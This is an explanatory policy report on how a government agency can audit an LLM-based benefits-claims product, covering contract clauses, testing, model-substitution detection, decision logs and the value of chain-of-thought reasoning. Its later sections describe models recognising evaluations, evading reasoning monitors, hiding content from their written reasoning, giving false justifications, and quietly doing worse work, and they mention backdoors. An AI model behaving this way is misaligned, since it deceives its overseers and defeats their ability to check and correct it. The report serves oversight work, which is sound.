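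In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms seem right. An agency that receives a vendor's test method can at least repeat the test, but Vought does not require it to. Vought asks agencies to add the terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend the contract. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

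The memorandum is stronger on remedies. Vought tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. If a vendor then refuses to correct a violation, the label supports terminating the contract for default. The agency no longer has to argue about whether a missing document mattered.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) wrote to its contracting staff about the new requirements in May. The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates: a form on which the office that needs the product selects the disclosures, standard wording for the solicitation, and contract terms. Military departments and other parts of the Pentagon may tailor the wording to the risk of each purchase, so two Pentagon contracts for the same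 model could require different documents.

MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's terms give contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an output appears to violate the principles. That deadline does not cover document requests in general. If the benefits agency used the same deadline for complaints about the claims product, the product could process 7,500 more claims, at 500 each working day, before the integrator had to answer. Fifteen business days may be reasonable for investigating a chatbot's disputed answer about history, but a complaint about a product used for decisions every day needs a faster first reply and perhaps a pause in the product's use in the meantime.

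### GSA's documentation duty and the trade-secret exception

According to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, the March draft of GSA's clause would have let the government request, among other documents, system documentation consistent with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from NIST, the US standards agency. An agency could therefore have requested an account of how the supplier identified and handled risks, as well as a product manual.

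Companies worried about how much they would have to reveal. GSA's June proposal added that contractors need not disclose proprietary source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces) or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The March draft had no such protection.

Source code and weights are easy to identify, and the benefits agency could do without both. Its analyst could not work out from the weights why refusals rose. Trade secrets are much harder to identify. Under federal law, the term covers information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A prompt that the integrator refined over a year could meet that definition, and so could the integrator's test cases. An exception for trade secrets could therefore cover the two documents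 that the agency most wants to see. The agency can prevent this by naming both in the order and agreeing to keep them confidential.

*GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that, under the September text, the government does not acquire ownership of a contractor's existing models, configurations, workflows or scripts when the contractor uses them for the contract. Ownership should not determine who may read these materials. An agency can examine a prompt without owning it, just as a tenant's accountant can inspect a landlord's service-charge invoices.

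The final clause requires contractors to disclose some information even if the government doesn't request it. For example, MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must investigate and disclose whether anyone modified the LLM to meet a foreign government's requests or requirements. The government may also run its own automated tests of the LLM.

The clause helps less with the integrator's suppliers. According to Legal 500, a contractor can support its vetting of a subcontractor with existing audits, certifications or materials from FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves the security of cloud services. Reusing FedRAMP files saves everyone money. The files are good evidence that a host protects medical histories, but they don't cover whether a product treats a missing surgeon's letter as a reason for refusal.

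### What suppliers have reason to keep secret

Suppliers have three serious reasons to limit audits. A competitor could quickly copy a good prompt. Details of a filter can help someone get around it. And a host's servers hold many customers' files, so letting an auditor browse them freely would breach the privacy of people unconnected to the benefits agency.

Records held by the government also raise a security concern, because an agency that gathers information from several AI developers about how they protect themselves becomes a target as well. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reports that Senator Jim Banks urged the Pentagon in October 2026 to collect more of this information. He cited the case of a former Google engineer who was convicted of economic espionage in January for stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology to benefit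 businesses in China.

These concerns more often justify limiting how an audit is done than refusing one. The integrator can protect a prompt by having the auditor sign a confidentiality agreement, then read the prompt in a supervised room without copying it. The agency then receives the findings and the sentences that caused the problem. Vought's advice to avoid demanding weights where practicable takes the most valuable item off the list, and most agencies lose little by following it.

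On shared servers, the host can extract the records from the integrator's account without including other customers' records. It can also hire an independent firm to examine its controls once and give every customer the same report, as cloud companies already do for security. This spares the host a separate audit for each customer, but the report may not cover questions specific to the benefits agency.

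### People outside the contract

The rights described so far belong to the buyer, an auditor it chooses, or GAO. The warehouse worker has not signed a contract with the integrator and cannot invoke the audit clause, even though the decision is about him.

Schoolteachers in Houston were in a similar position. Their district rated them with scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from students' test results, and it used low scores as a ground for dismissal. SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets. The district did not have them either, so neither it nor the teachers could recalculate a score. If one teacher's score was wrong, the district would not correct it, because rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's.

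In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. The judge reasoned that the teachers had a protected interest in their jobs and no meaningful way to check the scores that threatened them. He rejected their other constitutional claims. He wrote that if a public body adopts a secret method that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop the policy and leave the trade secret alone, and he did not propose making SAS publish its formulas. The district settled later that year, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

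The decision came from a single trial court before a full trial, so other courts need not follow it. But its reasoning creates a problem for agencies, because a supplier may be entitled to keep its secret and the agency may then be unable to use the product for the decision it was bought for. The Supreme Court treated continued disability benefits as a protected interest in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), so someone whose payments an agency stops could raise a similar argument. The Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection. Securing access to the prompt and tests protects both the agency and claimants, provided that the confidentiality terms let the agency use what it learns in an appeal.

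The public may be unable to find out whether the government has an audit right at all. A news organisation had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract with a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. Readers cannot tell whether the section lets the Pentagon inspect OpenAI's records, lets OpenAI monitor the military's use of its technology, or does something else.

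The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence that those companies face less oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, which correspond to OpenAI's amendment.

All four original agreements provided for the companies to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and to forecast risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. The Pentagon needs the developers' knowledge, which few outsiders could replace. But the companies choose what to present in a briefing, and officials cannot easily notice omissions without access to the underlying records.

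Members of Congress have also struggled to obtain contract terms. In her letter of 6 July 2026, Senator Warren asked the defence secretary for the full terms agreed with all eight companies on the classified networks, including changes that either side had proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether the terms were identical and how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different models for the same task. She requested answers by 20 July, unclassified where practicable. According to Warren, earlier requests from Congress had produced no details beyond permission for "lawful operational use". A letter from one senator does not compel an answer, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and GAO can use its access rights where the agreement includes them.

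The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601) would make some reporting to the Pentagon compulsory. The bill is from Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. The second criterion would bring in a large integrator that trains no models of its own.

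Covered companies would have to report their security practices, who has access to their model weights, and any theft or sabotage. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that they would have to report past evasions of safeguards and unprompted model actions. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information is still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, and seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying model behaviour after determining that it is material. After a company reports a national security incident, the defence secretary would have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees.

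That last duty would give some legislators information they now have to request by letter. But the bill mainly addresses espionage and sabotage, and the Pentagon would learn mostly what the companies report. The bill would not help a civilian benefits agency. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a narrower proposed amendment that would have the defence secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider threats.

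The senators introduced S. 5601 on 29 September, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee. By mid-October neither chamber had passed it. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

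## Testing the system in use

The benefits agency can learn from the integrator's documents what the integrator tested and when, but it has to run its own tests to find out how the product treats claims today.

### The government's right to run its own tests

The GSA clause permits such tests. FedScoop reports that the September text lets the government run "automated assessments" of an LLM to check whether it is safe, truthful and unbiased, or to examine anything else officials choose. The clause overrides the supplier's commercial terms, so a ban on benchmarking in those terms should not stop the agency from testing.

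GSA's March draft contained two requirements that the benefits agency should repeat in its own order. Tests had to run on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", because caseworkers use the LLM with the integrator's prompt. The contractor also had to provide tools and interfaces for running the government's benchmarks (sets of test cases with known answers) automatically, because an agency that has to paste 3,000 claims into a web page by hand will not test often.

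The order should also expressly allow manual tests, because a claims expert typing in awkward cases may not count as conducting an "automated" assessment. It should fix the price of a test run. It should keep test claims out of the system that sends letters, so that no refusal letter goes out for an invented claim.

Agencies want test cases kept secret, while suppliers want to see them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a developer who knows the tests can change the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The March draft therefore treated benchmarks as Government Data, which suppliers may not use for training, and did not require the government to reveal them. But a supplier that loses a contract over a failed test needs to see the test to contest it, especially if the alleged failure is "unsolicited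 ideological content", a phrase with no agreed meaning.

GSA's June proposal offered a reasonable compromise. According to Jenner & Block, the government could test without warning and keep its benchmarks secret until it cited biased AI as the basis for an adverse action. The benefits agency could extend this approach to every kind of failure. It would show the integrator the failed cases, drop them from the test set, and keep the rest secret.

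### What an auditor can learn at each level of access

This kind of test uses only the system's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this black-box access, as distinct from white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to records of how a company built and deployed the system.

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the benefits agency could learn | What stays hidden |
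|---|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | Answers to inputs of the auditor's choice | How often the product recommends refusal for a given kind of claim | Whether the prompt, the model or a filter is responsible |
| Weights and internals | The model's parameters, its internal activity as it runs, and the ability to train it further | Unusual inputs that trigger failures, and abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out | The data and decisions that produced the model |
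| Training and deployment records | Data, code, methods and the company's own test results | Whether the supplier already knew of a weakness, and where to aim new tests | How the product behaves today |

Casper and colleagues criticise query-only audits on several grounds. An LLM accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets do not cover, such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour. Auditors also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it, so queries alone will not show which of the two refused a request. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

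An auditor who has the model's weights can use software to calculate, rather than guess, which small changes to an input would push the model toward a failure, and then make those changes. Auditors can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally doesn't show. Developers fear that outsiders with this access could steal the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that reduces this risk by letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy its weights.

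*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what queries can do. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system being audited and carry less risk than stronger access. The two papers are compatible, since query access can be necessary without being sufficient, and the benefits agency has reason to agree partly with each.

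Its most likely problems come from the integrator's layer, such as the March sentence about gaps in medical records. An auditor can detect the effect of that sentence by running queries and trace the cause through the prompt and change approvals. Access to the weights would add little, and the agency has nobody who could use it. A defence ministry worried about a backdoor has a much better reason to ask for the weights. In both cases, Casper and colleagues are right to advise auditors to disclose their level of access, because a finding of "no bias" after 300 queries is much weaker than the same finding from someone who has also examined the internals.

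*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also argues that the results of query tests are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is the main advantage of testing over reading documents, but it holds only if the agency tests enough cases of the right kind, the supplier gives testers and caseworkers the same system, and the system treats both alike.

### How many claims the agency has to test

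Suppose the agency runs some past claims through the product and counts a failure whenever the product recommends refusing a claim that the rules clearly allow. If the agency finds no failures, what it can conclude depends on how many claims it tested.

If the true failure rate is p, a single test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The agency wants enough tests that a clean result would be unlikely, with a chance of 5% or less, if the failure rate were p or higher. This requires

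n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1%, n is 299. A product that fails on 1% of claims would pass all 299 tests slightly less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation of n. The table assumes that a caseworker needs half an hour to decide the correct answer for each test claim.

| Failure rate to rule out | Wrong refusals a month at that rate, in 10,000 claims | Tests needed, all passed | Caseworker hours |
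|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 1,500 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | 15,000 |

Computer time costs little, so most of the cost of testing is in judging the answers. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% would take one caseworker most of a year. These numbers apply only if no test fails. To allow one failure and still conclude that the rate is below 1%, the agency needs 473 tests.

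A random sample must be large to catch rare harms. If one claim in 10,000 contains a combination of facts that leads the product to recommend ending a dying person's payments, a test of 299 random claims would miss the problem about 97% of the time. The agency is more likely to find such failures by writing test cases based on complaints, appeals and the supplier's incident reports. These tests can show that a failure exists, but not how often it happens.

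Small groups cause a similar problem. If 2% of claimants need an interpreter, a random sample of 299 claims will include about six of them. If all six pass, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 39%. The agency would have to test almost 15,000 randomly sampled claims to get 299 from the group. It can instead draw all 299 directly from the group, which takes about six weeks of past claims, but it would then need a separate sample for every group it cares about.

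The formula also assumes that the test claims resemble real ones and are independent of each other. Staff tend to write tidy test files. If 30% of real files have gaps and none of the test files do, the product could fail on one in twenty of the incomplete files, or 150 claims a month, and still pass every test. Rewording 30 files ten times each produces 300 tests, but if all versions of a file pass or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as 30 tests and rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. If tired checkers overlook one failure in five, the number of tests needed rises from 299 to 373.

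A clean result applies to only one version of the product. If the integrator changed its prompt every week, the agency would need almost four full-time caseworkers just to judge 299 new claims each time. It would be less work to judge one set of claims once and rerun the product on them after each change, regularly replacing some of the claims in case the integrator tunes the product to them.

Reruns are also good for detecting a change. The March sentence turned two in every hundred recommendations from grant to refusal. Among 299 claims run before and after the change, about six would have flipped, and the chance of seeing no flips would have been about 1 in 400. An LLM can give different answers to the same input, so the agency should first run the old version twice to see how many recommendations flip without any change.

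### When the supplier serves a different model

Even if the agency has tested enough claims and the product has passed, the result applies only to the model that answered during the test. The host could later send some requests to a cheaper model and still charge for the advertised one. It could also make less dishonest changes, such as compressing the model to save memory or changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is.

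*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to detect such a switch, including statistical tests of the answers and benchmark scores. It considers hosts that compress the model, replace it for some randomly chosen requests, or evade known benchmarks. Random replacement is hard for an auditor to detect because most of the answers still come from the promised model.

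*API-TAIL* (2026), a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses that case. The auditor runs a separate copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. A host's ordinary settings tend to shift the whole batch of answers, so the method first fits a single temperature to cancel the shift. It then counts the answers that are still very improbable and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host would be likely to produce.

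The researchers tried the method on 26 services that they classed as honest, each offering one of two models with published weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. To simulate cheating, they mixed answers from six other models into genuine ones. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Two earlier methods, adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, never detected the main substitutes at that rate. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees, plus a few minutes on a graphics processor.

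The method often missed one substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. In tests that imitated ordinary use, it detected the substitute 69% of the time when the answers came from an outside provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. Even when a quarter of the answers came from that platform, detection rose only to 7%. Replacing a model with its predecessor is probably one of the likelier substitutions in practice, and whether an auditor notices may depend on how the host runs the older model.

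To use this method, the benefits agency would also need the weights of the advertised model, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish for Claude, Gemini or GPT-6. The false-alarm figure leaves out ten services that compress their models heavily, add their own system prompt or ignore the temperature a customer requests. The claims product adds a system prompt, so it resembles these services more than the 26 included. An auditor who has the complete prompt could also give it to the local copy, which should reduce this problem.

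Version pinning is a simpler protection. The order names an exact release of the model, and the integrator agrees not to move to another until the agency has tested it. The order should also pin the system prompt, filters and temperature, because changing any of them can alter recommendations even when the model's name stays the same. Pinning works only while the developer keeps the pinned release available.

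It also relies on the supplier's word, because the supplier's software writes the version number on each record. To check for unannounced changes, the agency could rerun 50 fixed claims every Monday. A sudden shift in the results would be reason to question the integrator, although it would not reveal the cause. Cai and colleagues discuss a stronger method, which uses a protected area of the processor to help prove which model is running. They note trade-offs in security and performance, and hosts would have to adopt the hardware. Proving which model handled the warehouse worker's claim would not show whether it handled the claim well.

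### When the model recognises a test

The test could still mislead if the supplier serves the right model but that model behaves differently when it appears to be under test.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer, a news publication about AI. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to the model, concluded that this made its tests less useful.

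One response is to check the reasoning a model writes before its answer for remarks about being tested, but this is becoming less reliable. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did, so, as Transformer points out, it may recognise tests even more often than its remarks suggest. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the company's monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, and the company found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. Still, if a model does not mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it did not recognise the test.

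None of this shows that a model would treat a disability claim differently during a test. An ordinary medical file may be harder to recognise as a test than a scenario an evaluator invented. A model can also mention that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. The benefits agency should take the risk seriously mainly because it can reduce it with little effort.

The agency can draw its test claims from real past cases, change the names and dates, and submit them through an ordinary caseworker's account. Spread over a month, 299 test claims come to about 15 a day among 500 real ones, which makes the test much harder for the supplier's staff to spot than if all 299 arrived in one minute. The agency has to keep a private list of the test claims so that nobody acts on them. Its inference logs can supply the cases, but not always the correct answers, because the original decisions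 may have been wrong. Two caseworkers should therefore judge each claim afresh without seeing the product's recommendation.

The agency can also submit some claims twice, once as they are and once with a header that identifies them as part of a benchmark. If the recommendations differ more than they do between two ordinary runs, the header has an effect. If they don't, this header makes no difference, but the model may still respond to some other, unnoticed sign that a claim is part of a test.

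Tests can't settle this completely, so the agency also needs to monitor the product in daily use. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as parts of oversight. For example, the agency could compare the share of test claims the product recommends refusing with the share for all claims that month. If the product recommended refusing 30% of the test claims and 34% of the real ones, the gap could easily be due to chance with 299 test claims, but chance would be an unlikely explanation with 2,995 drawn at random from the same month.

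### When the model does worse work on some tasks

The product might also do worse work on some kinds of claim without any outward sign. If it openly refuses, the caseworker at least knows to read the file herself, but a careless summary of a medical report looks much like a careful one.

An average score can hide poor performance on one type of claim. Suppose the product makes the right recommendation for 96% of claims about physical injuries but only 80% of claims about mental illness. If one claim in eight concerns mental illness, about 94% of the recommendations in a random sample would be correct. The agency would notice the problem only if it split the results by type of claim.

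Even then, the gap might exist only because claims about mental illness are harder to decide. To isolate the effect of a single fact, the agency can take 500 past claims and make a matched pair from each, with two versions that are identical except for one fact that should not affect eligibility, such as an old prison sentence. Suppose both versions get the same recommendation in 480 pairs. In the other 20, the system recommends refusing only the version with the prison sentence 15 times and only the version without it five times. If the prison sentence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The agency would have good reason to run more pairs and question the integrator.

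Matched pairs have an advantage over the tests described earlier because nobody has to decide the correct answer for each claim before comparing the two versions. For the same reason, they cannot detect work that is equally bad in both versions. They also cover only the differences that someone thought to test. An agency that tries 20 harmless facts should expect about one to look suspicious at the 5% level by chance. Some facts are also hard to change alone. If the tester replaces a back injury with depression, the medical evidence has to change too, and a different recommendation may then be correct.

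## What an inference log must record

The warehouse worker with the back injury is appealing against a refusal that a caseworker signed on 12 March. To answer him, the agency needs the record of his own claim. Matched pairs can show that an old prison sentence changes the product's recommendations across 500 claims, but they cannot explain what happened in his case.

### One claim, field by field

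The product calls the model several times to process the worker's file, perhaps 30 times, to summarise each medical report, extract dates, check each eligibility rule and draft the recommendation. The log must therefore record every call, with the claim number and a sequence number so that software can put the calls back in order. The table shows an invented entry for the last call and what the caseworker did next.

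| Field | Entry for the worker's claim | Question the agency cannot answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Caseworker 117, 12 March, 10:42:07 | Who saw the recommendation, and had the integrator already changed its instructions? |
| Full prompt and system instructions | Version 14, complete, with the new sentence: "Treat a gap of more than 60 days in treatment as recovery" | What did the suppliers tell the model to do? |
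| Retrieved documents | Page 1 of the surgeon's letter and physiotherapy notes up to November, with the text of each passage | Did the model receive the evidence in the worker's favour? |
| Model version and settings | The exact release, temperature zero, the length limit | Had the agency tested the model that answered? |
| Tool calls | A search of the appointments database, which returned two missed visits | Where did a fact come from that is not in the file? |
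| Output | "Refuse", with the reasons as the screen displayed them | What did the caseworker read before she signed? |
| Filters triggered | The host's filter removed a sentence about painkiller overdose | Did the model leave something out, or did a filter remove it? |
| Official's action and reason | Accepted after four minutes: "no treatment since November" | What did the caseworker decide, and on what grounds? |

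Explaining this refusal requires both the instructions and the retrieved passages. Page 2 of the surgeon's letter described continuing treatment, but the integrator's search software did not select that page. In the passages the model received, treatment appeared to stop in November, and the new sentence in its instructions was to interpret the gap as recovery. If the log had kept the instructions but not the retrieved passages, the agency would have blamed the new sentence alone and left the faulty search in place.

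The log should hold the text of each passage as well as a link, because a link opens the current version of the document and the hospital may have corrected the letter since. GSA's March draft called for both, in the form of "direct links and relevant excerpts". The same draft would have made the system report which model it chose for each step and why. Some products send easy steps to a cheaper model, so one claim can pass through several models, and the log needs the model's version number for each call. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that responded.

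Agencies often forget to log the caseworker's decision, the last row of the table, because it happens outside the model. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to log what reviewers decide, including any step they take to challenge or override the system and the considerations behind it. The screen should not fill in the caseworker's reason from the paragraph the product generated. If it does, the 10,000 reasons logged each month will not be evidence of the caseworkers' own reasoning.

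Legislation gives little guidance on which fields to log. The EU's AI Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, so a European benefits agency would have to write its own list. Logs for those biometric systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

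### Billing, security and decision logs

An integrator that promises "full logging" may mean a billing log or a security log, but only a decision log contains the fields in the table. In a benefits agency, an inference log has to be a decision log. A billing log records the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes). It could show that a call took place at 10:42 and what it cost. A security log records who signed in, which files they opened and who changed their permissions. It could show that an engineer at the integrator opened the worker's medical history one night.

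Contract language can obscure these differences. GSA's June proposal required "audit logging systems" that tracked processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data", as quoted in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), a submission from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors. Prompts and outputs are Government Data, so a log that met this requirement could not contain the worker's prompt or the recommendation. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* reports that the final terms also require audit logging systems, but that wording may not give an agency a decision log.

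GSA had a good reason to keep content out of such logs, since it wanted to stop suppliers' staff from reading government files. The benefits agency can respect that aim by having the integrator keep a security log without content and sending the complete entries to a storage account that the agency controls. The agency should also ask who will switch the recording on, because AWS's Bedrock, for example, saves full prompts and answers to a customer's own storage only if the customer enables the feature.

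The Coalition called logging every use unworkable for contractors whose staff use commercial AI tools as everyday aids, because each employee would have to note each use. That objection is fair for a consultant who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, but it does not apply to the claims product, where software can write the record without effort from the caseworker.

### From one appeal to everyone affected

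Once the agency understands the worker's case, it can look for others like it. Suppose the integrator used version 14 of its instructions for four weeks, during which the product handled 10,000 claims and recommended refusing 3,400 of them. The agency searches those 3,400 entries for a gap of more than 60 days in the passages the model received, and finds 900. At half an hour each, caseworkers could review these in 450 hours. If the log did not record the passages or the version of the instructions, the agency would have to reopen all 3,400 refusals, which would take 1,700 hours, or wait for people to appeal, which many would never do.

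This search would catch the combined fault, but it would miss refusals caused by the faulty search software alone. To find those, the agency would have to check the passages in each entry against the full medical file for relevant pages the software had skipped.

The agency can also use the log to calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that caseworkers rejected. It can compare this rate across offices, types of claim and versions of the instructions. If caseworkers overruled 5% of refusals before version 14 and 7% afterwards, they were probably catching some of the new errors. It is harder to tell from the rate whether caseworkers review claims well.

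A log does not show which recommendations were right, and it covers only the calls that pass through the recording software. If a caseworker pastes a medical report into a chatbot on her own phone, the log will not record it.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

The agency may want to rerun the worker's claim without the new sentence to find out whether that sentence caused the refusal. A complete log entry makes this possible because it holds the prompt, the passages, the results of each tool call and the settings. But the product can answer differently even when the agency changes nothing.

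A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the token (a word or part of a word) it rates most probable. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

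The cause is rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A host's server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally rated words the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. The recommendation in the worker's case could therefore have depended slightly on how busy the host was at 10:42.

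He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition stayed the same for any group size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. The developers of SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models, later added similar modes, and SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about 34%. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can use one of these modes. A customer of a shared service can use one only if the host offers it, and it doesn't help after the developer has withdrawn the model.

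The log must store the original output, because the agency cannot count on producing it again. A replay is still useful as an experiment if the agency repeats it. The agency could run the worker's final call 20 times as logged and 20 times without the new sentence. If the product recommended refusal 19 times with the sentence and four times without it, the sentence clearly mattered. If the call as logged led to refusal only 11 times out of 20, the recommendation would have been close to a coin toss, and whoever hears the appeal should know that.

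### What a model's written reasoning is worth

A model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, may omit the factors that determined its answer. If the worker's entry included this reasoning, an appeal officer might read "treatment ended in November, so the claimant has recovered" and consider the matter settled.

In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The researchers also rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

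These models are old, and the measure is strict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures, so the 25% figure may well understate how much the reasoning reveals. Still, an appeal officer who searched the text for "missed appointments" could find nothing even though the two missed visits had influenced the result.

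Newer models can also do more without writing anything down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which AISI published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate study that also used puzzles and other tasks, gives a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

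A caseworker needs about half an hour to decide a disability claim. That time is not directly comparable to the time for mathematics problems, because the tasks differ. But the results make it plausible that a model could weigh much of the caseworker's evidence without leaving any written trace.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Astra followed instructions to alter what it wrote in reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor. AISI gave explicit instructions in its tests and published no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. If an integrator gave the claims product such an instruction,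 it would be in the prompt, and a complete log would show it.

Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models become easier to monitor as they write longer reasoning. But more text can also mislead. In one simulation that Exame describes, AISI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The checker failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither an explanation nor the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A fluent paragraph might persuade a busy appeal officer just as easily.

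The agency should log the model's reasoning when it is available and treat it as a lead to check. If the agency suspects that the missed appointments counted against the worker, it can remove them from the prompt and run the call another 20 times. This tests how the appointments affected the recommendation, whether or not the model mentioned them.

### The GSA rule on intermediate steps

According to MeriTalk, the GSA clause requires systems that use reasoning, retrieval or agentic steps to reach an answer to provide a summary of the steps they record. The summary must be available in the product's user interface, if it has one, and through a documented interface that other software can use. The software interface must also give access to an administrative audit trail. The clause specifies that suppliers do not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

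GSA was right to draw that line, because no supplier can yet guarantee a true account of why a model gave little weight to a surgeon's letter. A duty to provide one would mostly produce confident explanations of doubtful accuracy. But the terms "summary" and "steps it records" are too loose. For the worker's claim, "retrieved medical evidence, applied eligibility rules, drafted recommendation" would be an accurate summary but too general to be useful. A product that records few steps also has little to summarise. The March draft listed minimum contents: the main actions and decision points, the routing decisions, and the sources with excerpts. The benefits agency can copy that list into its order.

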